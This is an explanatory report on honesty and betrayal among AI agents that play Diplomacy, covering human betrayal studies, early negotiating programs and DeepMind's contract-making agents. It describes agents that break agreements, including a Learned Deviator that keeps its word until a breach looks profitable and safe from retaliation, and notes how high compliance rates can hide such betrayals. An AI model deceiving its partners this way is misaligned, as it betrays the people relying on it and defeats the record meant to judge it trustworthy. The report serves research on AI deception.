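# Honesty and betrayal in AI agents that play Diplomacy

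## The rules of Diplomacy and what honesty means in it

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players that Allan B. Calhamer devised in 1954 and first published in 1959. Each player commands the armies and fleets of one European power in the years before the First World War and tries to gain control of the continent. Players spend most of the game talking. They propose alliances, trade plans and make promises, usually in private, but the rules don't require them to keep their word. They then all write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time.

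AI researchers have worked on Diplomacy since the 1980s (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*). The game interests them because players must cooperate and compete at once, whereas chess and Go are purely competitive. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues built agents at DeepMind that can agree to contracts and break them. CICERO, which Meta also presented in 2022, negotiates with people in English, and its designers steered it toward honesty. In 2025, Every's *AI Diplomacy* had language models play one another, partly to find out whether systems designed as faithful assistants would keep their word in competition. Whether any of these agents is honest depends on what honesty means in a game that permits every lie, and the usual words for dishonesty are easy to confuse.

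### The board and the turn

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. According to the official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), randomly assigning powers to players is the game's only element of chance.

Thirty-four of the provinces on the map are supply centers, and each lets its owner keep one unit, an army or a fleet. Every power starts with three centers and three units, except Russia, which has four of each. The other twelve centers start neutral. A power that holds 18 centers after a fall turn wins.

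Each turn covers half a year, spring or fall. In person, players negotiate for 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. They may say anything, draw up written agreements, spread rumors or try to overhear their rivals, but under the rules these discussions and documents "do not bind a player". Each player then writes one order per unit: hold, move, support another unit, or (for a fleet) convoy an army across water. After the fall turn, players recount their centers and add or remove units to match. Researchers call the game "no-press Diplomacy" when it is played without negotiation and "press Diplomacy" when it is played with it, or "full-press" if the talk is free-form.

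### An attack that needs an ally

All units are equally strong, and a province can hold only one. If one unit attacks another without support, both stay where they are, which players call a standoff. To take the province, the attacker needs support from another unit next to the target. The supporting unit gives up its own move to add its strength of one to the attack, and it may belong to a different player.

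*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), a study of human players, gives an example of support. England has an army in Belgium, Germany has one in neighboring Ruhr, and France has one in Burgundy, which borders both provinces. England orders its army to move from Belgium to Ruhr, and France orders its army in Burgundy to support that move. If the German army holds, England attacks with a strength of two against Germany's one, so England takes Ruhr and the German army must retreat or leave the board.

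Suppose instead that France promises the support and then orders its army in Burgundy to hold. England now attacks one against one, the armies stand off, and England has wasted a turn. If France also has a unit in Picardy, which borders Belgium, it can do more damage by ordering the Burgundy army into Belgium with support from Picardy. The English army is still in Belgium because its own attack failed, so it is outnumbered two to one, and England loses a supply center.

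England's trust made that loss easier to inflict. A unit can receive support in place only if it is not ordered to move. An English fleet in the North Sea could have protected Belgium by supporting an army that stayed there, but that support fails once the army is ordered to Ruhr. Because all players reveal their orders at the same time, England discovers the broken promise only when it is too late to respond.

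### Why players talk, and why alliances end

Kramár and colleagues apply the economists' term "cheap talk" to Diplomacy, which means messages that are free to send and don't bind the sender. A player can give any legal order regardless of earlier promises, and only the orders determine the next position on the board. Press Diplomacy is therefore the same game as no-press Diplomacy, except that players can talk.

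Cheap talk can still be very useful. A support order has to match the supported move exactly, so France cannot help England into Ruhr without knowing that England intends to move there. If France also wants Germany weakened, both players gain from the exchange, and England has reason to believe France's promise of support, because keeping it is in France's own interest. That reason disappears when keeping the promise is no longer France's best move.

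Each player starts with three or four of the 22 units on the board. A power can support its own attacks, but a defender can support its own units too, and a power that concentrates against one neighbor leaves itself open to the others. In the rules summary that accompanies the CICERO article, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) write that standoffs often keep players from making effective progress alone, which drives them into agreements and temporary alliances. Niculae and colleagues likewise describe outright victory as rare and hard to achieve without help.

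Players need allies to reach 18 of the 34 centers, but these alliances are temporary because only one player can hold that many. That player wins outright and, under the scoring that Brown and colleagues describe, gets 100% while everyone else gets nothing. Most games end without an outright winner. The survivors may agree to a draw, or play may stop at a fixed date and a scoring system divides the points.

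A player can still gain by taking an ally's centers. Meta's experiments stopped at the end of 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player's share is the square of their center count divided by the sum of all players' squares. Suppose the counts are 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0. The leader's share is 100/238, or 42%. If the leader takes two centers from an ally who has eight, the leader's share rises to 144/254, or 57%, while the ally's falls from 27% to 14%. To do better by staying loyal, the leader would have to expect a larger gain from the alliance in later turns, and few turns remain near the end of a game.

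### Hidden names and known players

The consequences of breaking a promise depend partly on who will remember it. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that players in the online league where Meta tested CICERO could not see one another's usernames during a game. If France breaks a promise to England in 1902, England knows this for the rest of the game and can warn others. In the next game, however, nobody can tell which player was France, so nobody can take revenge or reward an old ally.

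Friends, club members and tournament regulars can remember how others played in earlier games. They can refuse to trust someone because of a game months earlier, or stay loyal for reasons unrelated to the position on the board. Betrayal can also affect relationships outside the game. In a forum post, *Human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*, one player recalls two games of at least six hours each, the second of which left some distrust among the participants. That is a single anecdote, but the game has a wide reputation for ending friendships.

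An AI agent also risks being attacked if other players can identify it. In Meta's earlier no-press experiments, several human players said they had tried to work out which power was the program so that they could attack it. Brown and colleagues explain that this was one reason Meta did not tell CICERO's opponents that they were playing against an AI in that particular game. Results from such games are therefore evidence about whether honesty helps a player within a single game among strangers, but much weaker evidence about players who expect to meet again.

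### Lies, broken commitments and betrayals

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of lying. The most widely accepted one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, requires a statement that the speaker does not believe and an intention that someone else come to believe it. In this report, a lie is a statement that the speaker takes to be false, made so that the listener will believe it. The statement need not be false. If Turkey frightens Austria with an invented Russian plot, Turkey has lied even if Russia happens to be planning exactly that. A promise is a lie if the speaker does not intend to keep it.

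A commitment is a statement that one will take, or refrain from, a certain action, and it is broken if the speaker's final orders do not match it, whatever the reason. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), who tested CICERO against human players in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, put this as a formula. Let *a* be the action that a player commits to in a message, and *A* the set of orders that the player finally submits. Then

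BC(*a*, *A*) = 1 if *a* ∉ *A*, and 0 otherwise.

Saying yes to another player's proposal counts as committing to it. The formula contains no term for what the player was thinking.

Deception means causing false beliefs in others to gain something. It includes lying but doesn't require a false statement, and Wongkamjan and colleagues remark that some top players deceive on purpose while never saying anything untrue. Premeditated deception is a narrower category that means making a commitment one already plans to break. Critics later accused CICERO of it.

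Betrayal, which players call a stab, is acting against an ally who was relying on an agreement. Because betrayal consists of actions, researchers can look for it without reading any messages. Niculae and colleagues define a friendship as at least two consecutive and reciprocated acts of support over at least three seasons. If a friendship ends in at least two hostile acts, they count it as a betrayal by the player who committed the first one.

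Four versions of the Belgian example show how far these terms come apart. In each of them England and France are allies.

| Case | What France tells England | What France orders | What France intends when speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned breach | Burgundy will support you into Ruhr | Burgundy attacks Belgium, with support from Picardy | To attack Belgium |
| Change of plan | Burgundy will support you into Ruhr | Burgundy attacks Belgium, with support from Picardy | To support England; a warning from Italy comes later |
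| Misleading truth | Burgundy will not move this turn | Burgundy supports an attack on Belgium from Picardy | To attack Belgium while England thinks it safe |
| Wrong order | Burgundy will support you into Ruhr | Burgundy supports the army in Belgium to stay there | To support England |

All five terms fit the planned breach. France states an intention it does not have, so the promise is already a lie and premeditated deception when France makes it. France's orders then break the promise, which makes the breach a broken commitment and a betrayal as well.

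In the change-of-plan case, France means its promise to England when it makes it. Italy then warns France that England is about to turn on it, and France decides to strike first. France has broken its commitment and betrayed England, but it has not lied. Whether it has also deceived England is debatable. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception, even if the speaker may not have intended to deceive, because it leaves the listener acting on a false belief. On a stricter reading, France deceives England only if it exploits that belief, for instance by keeping quiet when it had time to give notice. If France repeats the promise after changing its mind, it is lying.

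The misleading truth is deception without a lie or a broken commitment. France keeps its word about Burgundy, since a supporting unit stays where it is, but it chose the sentence so that England would draw the wrong conclusion. This is also a betrayal if England was relying on an understanding that France would leave Belgium alone. The formula returns zero for the stated commitment, even though England loses as much as in the planned breach.

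In the last case, France forgot to write the destination. An order to support Belgium, with nothing after it, is a legal order to help the army there hold its ground, and Renegade Game Studios requires players to follow a mistaken order if it is legal. The support fails because the English army is trying to move. France has broken a commitment but done nothing else on the list. However, as Wongkamjan and colleagues note, a player who broke a promise deliberately may claim to have typed the order wrong, and that claim is a lie.

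### What messages and moves leave out

The planned breach and the change of plan have identical entries in the table for what France said and what France ordered. They differ only in what France intended when it made the promise, which neither a message log nor a list of orders records. Even finding Italy's warning in the log would not show which case it was, because France might have decided to break its promise before the warning came. If France had told Germany about the attack on Belgium a few minutes before promising England support, that would be strong evidence of a plan, but often there is no such message.

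Meta's researchers faced this problem when they prepared CICERO's training data. They wanted to label each message from past human games with the actions its sender had in mind. Bakhtin and colleagues write that the orders at the end of the turn did not reliably show those intentions, because the message might have been dishonest or later messages might have changed the sender's plans. The researchers therefore had to use a model to estimate the intended actions.

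Studies that compare what players say with what they do therefore measure broken commitments, whatever they call them. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a test of language models at full-press play, uses an AI judge to check each promise against the next set of orders, counting failures to act as well as direct violations. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of nine language models in six simpler games, uses "lie" for any action that differs from the announced one. But the researchers assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen to say anything. In most deviations, the model's written reasoning also showed no awareness of breaking a promise. This does not prove that the model had no intent to deceive, but it is a weak basis for calling the deviation a lie.

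A better way to learn whether a message was sincere is to ask the sender at the time. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov (2020) collected 17,289 messages from Diplomacy games in which senders marked whether they meant each one truthfully. When a player breaks a promise marked as sincere, then if the mark was honest, the player changed plans or made a mistake. Researchers can sometimes record a program's plans without asking. CICERO writes its messages from a set of planned moves, which Wongkamjan and colleagues could log directly, but they had to ask the human players to enter their plans before each round of negotiation.

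## Human players and early programs before 2022

Two studies from before CICERO describe how people behave when their promises are not binding. Niculae and colleagues identified betrayals from players' orders, then examined the preceding messages. Peskov and colleagues had players mark their own lies. Programs that could bargain and break agreements already existed by then, but the strongest programs of 2019 and 2020 could not communicate.

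### How allies write before a betrayal

Niculae and colleagues collected 249 games from two online platforms, with 145,000 messages between players. A season in these games lasts nine days on average, so allies have plenty of time to write to each other. In one game, Germany offered to support an Austrian campaign in the east. Austria replied, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through," and then invaded Germany.

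Friendships in these games were about five times as likely to turn into hostility as the reverse. The probability of a breakup fell from 35% for friendships two seasons long to 23% for those lasting ten seasons or more. A simple comparison of betrayed and loyal friendships could therefore reflect only the difference in their ages. To prevent this, the researchers matched each betrayal with a friendship of similar length, at a similar point in the game, that never ended in betrayal. They also excluded all messages sent after the last friendly act, so the victim was still cooperating throughout the period they studied.

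Future betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships. They also used fewer words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims did. On average they were slightly more polite than their victims, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Shortly before the betrayal it reversed, as the betrayer became less polite and the victim became more polite and made more requests.

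A player who knows that an alliance is about to end has little reason to plan for its future. Niculae and colleagues speculate that the betrayer's extra cheerfulness is overcompensation. They also suggest that the victim's plans and requests may strain the alliance and help cause the betrayal, in which case some betrayers may have been sincere when they wrote these messages. The study links a style of writing to a later attack but doesn't show when the betrayer decided to attack.

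The signal is also weak. The researchers trained a classifier on 663 seasons from friendships that ended in betrayal and 712 from friendships that lasted. It labeled 57% of seasons correctly, while always answering "lasting" would be right 52% of the time. They trained a second classifier to identify the last season before a betrayal, using only friendships that ended in one, where such seasons made up 14% of the total. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged seasons that were correct with the share of actual last seasons that it flagged, was 0.31. Flagging every season would score about 0.25.

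Niculae and colleagues say that their classifier did better than the victims, whom they place at chance level. But the chance-level figure results from how they built the dataset and doesn't measure the victims' judgment. Every victim in the dataset was still helping the betrayer, so it contains only people who failed to act on any suspicion. A player who saw the danger and attacked first would count as the betrayer, and one who quietly stopped helping might not appear at all. The result shows that messages contain some warning that these victims missed, but not that the classifier reads allies better than people do.

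### Lies that players marked themselves

Peskov and colleagues had the sender of each message mark whether it was a lie and the recipient mark whether they believed it. Together, the labels identify which lies were believed and which true messages were doubted.

Senders marked fewer than 5% of their messages as lies. A recipient who believed every message would therefore be right more than 95% of the time without detecting a single lie, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of lie detection. The researchers' best model used the earlier conversation and the balance of power between the two players. It detected lies nearly as well as the recipients, who were themselves poor at it. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a later study of deception in Diplomacy negotiations, notes that skilled players learn to recognize offers that are too good to be true, while typical players struggle to.

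Players may keep fewer than 95% of their promises despite the low share of lies, because many messages are greetings, questions or comments on the last turn, which give little occasion to lie. Players can also break promises that they marked as true. In the 2024 games between people and CICERO, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that a human playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the reply as truthful, and then moved there.

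Experienced players also say that they lie rarely. According to *Good Players Make the Best Allies*, an article on the hobby site The Diplomatic Pouch, good players "only lie when necessary", while poor players assume that the game is all about lying. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, has argued that a lie may win a fleet or secure a border, but an exposed liar will struggle to find useful allies afterward. Neither source advises players never to lie, and the article says that you can count on good players "up until they decide to stab you". Players who want to be trusted also have a reason to call themselves honest, so their word is not strong evidence of how often they lie.

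The baseline for comparison is therefore a human player who tells the truth in most messages but may still attack an ally when the gain is large enough. A program could lie no more often than people do and still be a dangerous ally.

### Programs that made and broke agreements

Programs have played Diplomacy badly for almost as long as the game has been in print. Danny Loeb, who built one, repeats a legend that the first postal game, in 1963, included an automaton that was eliminated by the game year 1903. In 1982 the publisher Avalon Hill sold a computer version, but it was mainly a game master and played poorly.

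*Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations* (Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, 1989) describes a more serious attempt from the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, a program called Diplomat that had over 10,000 lines and took three programmers three years. It negotiated with people in a formal language of declarations, questions, suggestions and answers. In one message, Turkey announces that it will attack Serbia, that Russia will help, and that Russia will move from Warsaw to Galicia.

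When Diplomat received such a proposal, it first filled in missing details, then searched for sets of orders that fitted the proposal and estimated what each side would gain or lose from them. Finally, it compared the result with its other options and accepted, refused or asked for more detail. Diplomat treated an agreement as valid until the other player said or did something that contradicted it. Kraus and colleagues had found that human negotiators do the same.

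Loyalty was one of Diplomat's adjustable personality traits, along with aggressiveness and willingness to take risks. The program also estimated other players' loyalty from their actions and messages. In a test of 63 agreements, it correctly predicted in 92% of cases whether the ally intended to keep the agreement. That figure is hard to judge because the paper does not report how many agreements the allies kept. If they kept 58 of the 63, a program that always predicted loyalty would have done just as well.

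Kraus and colleagues wrote that Diplomat, which they did not try to make honest, was hard to distinguish from a human player partly because it broke agreements as people do. They also reported that it played better than experienced players. *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995), a later article on the same program, lists the ability to keep or break promises among the essentials of good play.

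Later programmers could use a shared system, the Diplomacy Artificial Intelligence Development Environment (DAIDE). It runs the game and passes messages between programs in a symbolic language with numbered levels. A program at level 0 cannot send messages, while one at level 20 can propose peace, alliances and specific orders. Because these proposals have fixed meanings, a program can check a partner's orders against them without interpreting ordinary prose.

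*DipBlue* (Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, 2015) presents an agent of the same name that uses a similar language on a related platform called DipGame. The agent keeps a trust score for each of the other players, starting at 1. The score falls when a player attacks or breaks an agreement, and rises when a player keeps an agreement or is close enough to attack but doesn't. An attack by a trusted ally lowers the score more than the same attack by an enemy. When the agent chooses its orders, the more it trusts a player, the less it values attacking that player and the more weight it gives to that player's requests.

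DipBlue can break its own agreements too. It may accept a deal while relations are good, then rate the agreed order poorly because its trust in the partner has fallen. This is more like a person changing plans than telling a premeditated lie.

Ferreira and colleagues ran 70 games for each of several line-ups, mostly with five or six seats filled by DumbBot, a simple program that doesn't negotiate. DipBlue got its best result alongside Naive, a version of itself that makes deals but cannot tell when a partner breaks them. Naive did worse in those games than a version of DipBlue that could not negotiate. Two full DipBlues in the same game did worse than DipBlue had done alongside Naive.

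Ferreira and colleagues conclude that betrayal benefits the betrayer less when the victim can detect it. That is plausible, but the second DipBlue that replaced Naive could commit betrayals as well as detect them. DipBlue may have done worse because its new partner punished it, betrayed it, or both.

### What researchers gained by removing talk

In 2019, Paquette, Lu and colleagues in Montreal and Michigan studied the version of the game without messages in *No Press Diplomacy*. They wanted an agent to learn the game's mechanics first, without also having to learn natural language. They collected 156,468 human games and trained a neural network, DipNet, to predict the orders that people gave. About two thirds of the games came from press Diplomacy, in which players exchange messages, but the dataset left the messages out, so DipNet could learn about negotiation only through the moves it had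 produced.

This approach produced a much stronger player than hand-written rules had. Against six copies of Albert, the best earlier program, one DipNet won 28.9% of games outright, while one Albert won 5.8% against six copies of DipNet.

In the same paper, Paquette and colleagues show what the game loses when players cannot talk. They counted how often human players supported another power's unit, and how often the supported attack or defense would have failed without that help.

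| Human games | Share of support orders that help another power | Share of that help that was decisive |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| Public messages only | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| Private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |

Players who could talk in private gave decisive help about three times as often as those who could not, though they did not help each other more often overall. Talk may not explain the whole gap, because different people may choose different versions of the game. But the gap is consistent with the rules, since a support order must match the supported move and talking lets players agree on both.

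DipNet learned by imitation, and further training against copies of itself barely changed its strength. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, found a way for agents to improve on human play through reinforcement learning, which means learning from the results of their own games. The difficulty was the number of options: players have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders on each turn. The DeepMind researchers therefore had the program sample a few candidate sets of orders for one power, and *B* likely combinations of orders for the other six. It gives each candidate *c* the score

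Q(*c*) = (1/*B*) Σₖ *v*(*T*(*s*, *c*, *b*ₖ)).

Here *s* is the current position, *b*ₖ is one sampled combination of the other powers' orders, *T* gives the resulting position, and *v* estimates how well the power will do from there. The program plays the candidate with the highest average. The researchers then train the network to imitate these improved choices and repeat the process.

A team at Facebook (now Meta) built SearchBot, a program that also searches for good moves during the game (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*). A network that imitates people suggests plausible orders for all seven powers, and SearchBot then simulates the current turn hundreds or thousands of times. After each simulation, it calculates how much better each option would have done than its current mix of choices and shifts probability toward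 the options with the largest accumulated gains. In 116 anonymous games on a popular website, SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6%, against 14.3% for the average player, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players on the site.

These methods do not represent promises. Suppose France is choosing between supporting England into Ruhr and attacking Belgium. The DeepMind formula scores each option by the positions it is likely to lead to, and the state *s* includes no messages from France to England because France sent none. Without statements, players could not lie or break commitments, so researchers had nothing to compare their orders with.

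Deception and betrayal are still possible without messages. Paquette and colleagues explain that players signal through orders, for instance by supporting a neighbor's unit to propose an alliance. A player could send that signal to make the neighbor leave a border unguarded. Niculae and colleagues' definition of betrayal can also be applied using orders alone, so researchers could have counted how often these agents turned on a power that had been helping them. But they mainly wanted to build stronger players, and they judged their agents by wins, scores and rankings. Researchers returned to the question of honesty when DeepMind built on no-press agents to make negotiators that could agree to contracts.

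## DeepMind's agents and the punishment of broken agreements

Kramár and colleagues used the silent agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained, without changing their networks. Each agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each set of orders in a position, and a value function, which estimates every player's chance of winning from that position. Seven identical agents should each win one game in seven, so an agent's chance at the start is about 0.14. The researchers gave these agents a way to agree on the next turn's orders. They first made every agreement binding, to measure how much bargaining helps, and then let some agents break agreements.

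### A contract as a limit on orders

A contract covers two players and one turn. Kramár and colleagues write it as *D* = (*R*ᵢ, *R*ⱼ), where *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ are the sets of orders that players *i* and *j* may still give. In their example, Red must move a unit from Piedmont to Marseilles and may not move another from Ruhr to Burgundy, while Green must move from Brest to Gascony. Players break the contract by giving orders outside their permitted set. Wongkamjan and colleagues later applied essentially the same test to promises in English.

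An agent that keeps a contract uses its ordinary policy with the forbidden orders removed, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one:

π*ᴿ*(*a*) = π(*a*) / Σ π(*a*′), summing over all *a*′ in *R*, if *a* is in *R*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose France's policy gives a 50% chance to holding in Burgundy, 30% to attacking Belgium and 20% to supporting England. If a contract forbids the attack, the chance of holding rises to 71% and the chance of supporting England rises to 29%.

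The same calculation lets an agent estimate what a contract is worth before agreeing to it. The agent uses the silent agents' method of averaging the value function over random draws of likely orders, first with all seven players unrestricted and then with the two partners limited to what the contract allows. The difference between the two averages is the contract's estimated worth. The simulation covers only one turn, and the value function estimates the outcome of the rest of the game.

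### Peace between two players

Kramár and colleagues tested two negotiation protocols. Under Mutual Proposal, any two players have only one possible contract, which takes effect if both propose it. For Diplomacy, they chose a peace contract, under which neither player may try to enter a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply center the other owns, or help anyone else do so.

Each agent simulates the next turn with and without the peace, and proposes the peace if that gives it a higher value. The other player makes the same calculation for itself, so the agent doesn't need to work out whether that player benefits. An agent can be at peace with several neighbors at once, and its orders must then respect all of the contracts.

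The estimates are noisy because they depend on random draws. To reduce the noise, an agent reuses the draws from the simulation without peace and replaces only the orders that would break a peace contract. The two averages then differ because of the contract, not because one simulation had luckier moves. The agents also assume that no other pair of players will reach an agreement that turn. This assumption makes the calculation manageable but is often false.

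### Bargaining over exact moves

The other protocol, Propose-Choose, lets two players arrange the support that an attack usually needs, which a peace contract cannot do because it only rules out attacks. A Propose-Choose contract names the exact orders that both partners will give to all their units. Each agent may propose one contract to each of the other six players. It then chooses a single contract from all those it has proposed or received, and a deal takes effect only if both partners choose it. At most three pairs can therefore reach a deal in a turn, which leaves at least one of the seven players without one.

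An agent that proposes a deal mainly good for itself will probably see its partner choose someone else. To find deals that both sides might accept, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard idea from game theory. It selects the deal with the largest value of

(*d*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ⁰)(*d*ⱼ − *d*ⱼ⁰),

where *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ are the partners' chances of winning with the deal, and *d*ᵢ⁰ and *d*ⱼ⁰ are their chances without it. A deal that leaves either partner worse off scores zero.

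Suppose France and England each have a 0.14 chance of winning without a deal. One contract would raise both chances to 0.18, and another would raise France's to 0.22 but England's only to 0.15.

| Contract | France's gain | England's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 for France, 0.18 for England | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| 0.22 for France, 0.15 for England | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |

The Nash solution selects the balanced contract, although the other one gives the two players a larger total. It also doesn't depend on the units used to measure each player's value, and it never selects a deal if another available deal would be better for both.

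The result changes if one partner has a better alternative. Suppose France could get 0.17 by making a deal with Germany instead. Its gain from the balanced contract falls to 0.01, which lowers the product to 0.0004. The contract that favors France now has a higher product, 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the agents choose it. The agents account for such alternatives by simulating the bargaining among all seven players. They start from what each pair would get without a deal, find the best deal for every pair, and raise each player's baseline if it could do better with someone else. They repeat this several times before deciding what to propose.

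There are too many possible contracts to check them all, so each agent samples sets of orders for itself and its possible partner. It keeps the sets with the highest estimated weighted sum of both players' values, then scores every combination of these.

Kramár and colleagues tested binding contracts in 10,000 games for each mix of negotiators and silent agents. Negotiators did better under both protocols, winning up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents with Propose-Choose and up to 56% more often with peace contracts. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game. If six negotiators each win 2.49 times as often as one silent agent, each negotiator wins about 15.6% of games and the silent agent wins 6.3%. Because only one player can win, the ratio in such a game is mostly due to the silent agent's low win rate.

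The researchers changed both the protocol and the type of contract, so the gap between 2.49 and 1.56 does not show that Propose-Choose is the better protocol. They note that Mutual Proposal might do better with a contract other than peace.

### Agents that sign and then attack

Kramár and colleagues next removed the assumption that agents keep their contracts. They built deviators, which negotiate exactly like the honest agents, so a partner cannot recognize them from their proposals. After agreeing to a contract, a deviator may give orders that the contract forbids.

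A Simple Deviator ignores its contracts when it chooses its orders. It doesn't try to break them, and may keep one if its highest-rated orders happen to comply. It doesn't expect its partner to keep the contract either.

A Conditional Deviator uses the contract to predict its partner's orders. Suppose France and England sign a contract in which the English army in Belgium attacks Ruhr with support from the French army in Burgundy. France simulates the turn, assuming that the army in Belgium will try to leave, and compares the best orders that keep the contract with the best orders overall. If attacking Belgium gives a higher value, even slightly, France attacks.

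Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators, and even Simple Deviators did significantly better than them. If a single deviator wins three times as often as each of six honest opponents, it wins a third of all games and each opponent wins a ninth.

The honest agents were unusually easy to exploit because they always assumed that partners would keep their contracts, and they kept signing new ones with a player that had just cheated them. People rarely behave like this for long. The experiment therefore shows how much a deviator can gain from partners that never learn, which is a useful upper limit on the gains from dishonesty among people but not an estimate of them.

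A Conditional Deviator is also shortsighted. Its value function was trained on games without contracts, so its estimates of future positions do not account for the possibility that a cheated partner will refuse further deals or retaliate. This omission does not hurt its results against partners that never react.

### Refusing deals and striking back

Kramár and colleagues then designed two kinds of agents that do react to broken contracts. Both start out as honest negotiators and compare a partner's orders with the contract after each turn. If the partner broke it, they treat that partner differently for the rest of the game. They respond only to breaches of their own contracts, so if France cheats England, Germany continues to deal with France as before.

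Binary Negotiators make no further agreements with a player that has cheated them. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) call this a mild reaction in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, their plain-language account of the research. The cheating player loses future deals with that partner but keeps whatever it took, and the partner does not go out of its way to attack it.

Sanctioning Agents do go out of their way. An ordinary agent *i* chooses the orders that give the highest *V*ᵢ, its own estimated chance of winning. After player *j* has broken a contract with it, a Sanctioning Agent instead maximizes

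*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ.

The number α sets how much weight the agent gives to hurting the deviator. If α is 0, the agent doesn't sanction at all. In the experiments α was 1, so the agent gave a one-point drop in the deviator's chances the same weight as a one-point rise in its own.

Punishing a broken agreement can set back the player who does it. For example, if France cheats England while England is fighting Germany, England may have to give up that campaign to attack France.

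| England's orders | England's chance of winning | France's chance of winning | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue against Germany | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Attack France | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

An agent that maximized only its own chance of winning would keep fighting Germany. A Sanctioning Agent instead attacks France, which reduces its own chance of winning by 0.02, an eighth of that chance, in order to reduce France's by 0.08. In this example it would make the same choice with any α above 0.25.

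The seven players' chances add up to one, so the 0.10 that England and France lose between them goes to the other five, who benefit from the punishment without contributing to it.

Both defenses worked, but sanctions worked better. Binary Negotiators sharply reduced the advantage of Conditional Deviators, and in some mixes of players they won more often than the deviators. Sanctioning Agents did significantly better than deviators when they made up a majority.

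The need for a majority makes sense because a Conditional Deviator breaks contracts for very small gains and soon turns most of the players it deals with against it. If five or six of them retaliate, it loses more than it gained. If most players are deviators, however, a Sanctioning Agent may have several of them to punish. The formula then subtracts each deviator's value, so the agent's own chance of winning becomes a smaller part of what it tries to maximize. Kramár and colleagues confirm that sanctioning puts an agent at a greater disadvantage as more agents deviate.

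### An agent that waits for the right moment

The deviators in these tests did not try to avoid punishment, so Kramár and colleagues built a Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until a turn when breaking one looks profitable and safe. It then behaves like a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

It uses two measurements to find that turn. The first, φ, is the immediate gain from a breach: the value of the best orders overall minus the value of the best orders that keep the contract. The second, ψ, estimates how much the agent has to lose from retaliation. Let *q*ᵢ be the agent's own chance of winning after the breach and *q*ⱼ that of its strongest contract partner. Then

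ψ = min(*q*ⱼ, 1 − *q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ).

The formula gives a low ψ in two situations. If France has a 0.60 chance of winning and its partner England has 0.05, ψ is 0.05, because England is too weak to retaliate much against a breach. If France has 0.30 and England has 0.65, the other five players share only 0.05, so ψ is also 0.05. England is powerful, but it already has good reason to attack France, its only serious rival, so France loses little by provoking it. If France has 0.25, England 0.35 and the others 0.40, ψ rises to 0.35 and a breach is dangerous.

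The Learned Deviator breaks its first contract when φ is above one threshold and ψ is below another. It is "learned" in that the researchers tried a grid of threshold pairs, with over 40,000 games for each, and kept the pair that won most often against six Sanctioning Agents. The agent doesn't learn during a game and isn't told that its opponents punish breaches. The sanctions affect its behavior only through this tuning, because thresholds that lead to early breaches lose too many games to be selected.

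| Result against six Sanctioning Agents | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honored | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won, of those with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in win rate over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The advantage is tiny. A player that wins 1.7% more often than each of six equal opponents wins about 14.5% of games, and each opponent wins 14.25%. Over 40,000 games, the standard error of such a win rate is about 0.17 percentage points. If the advantage was measured in the games used for tuning, it is hard to distinguish from luck, especially since the researchers picked the best of many threshold pairs. On this evidence, an agent gained very little from a well-timed breach when all its opponents punished breaches.

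### How 99.8% can hide a betrayal

Kramár and colleagues conclude that sanctions made communication in these games almost entirely truthful. That is correct when measured by the share of contracts kept, but this measure gives every contract the same weight, and the agent had no strong reason to break most of them. For example, an agent that signs 100 contracts in each of ten games might keep all of them in nine games and break two in the tenth, just when its partner can no longer recover. It would have honored 99.8% of its contracts but betrayed an ally in one game out of ten.

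A partner inside the game cannot learn much from the Learned Deviator's record either about whether it will break an agreement later. For the first 80 turns or so, the agent does exactly what an honest negotiator would do, so a good record shows only that the conditions for a breach have not yet arisen. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players also sometimes keep their promises until a crucial moment late in the game. They suggest that the similarity may come from the design of Diplomacy, which rewards a breach that the victim will find difficult to respond to.

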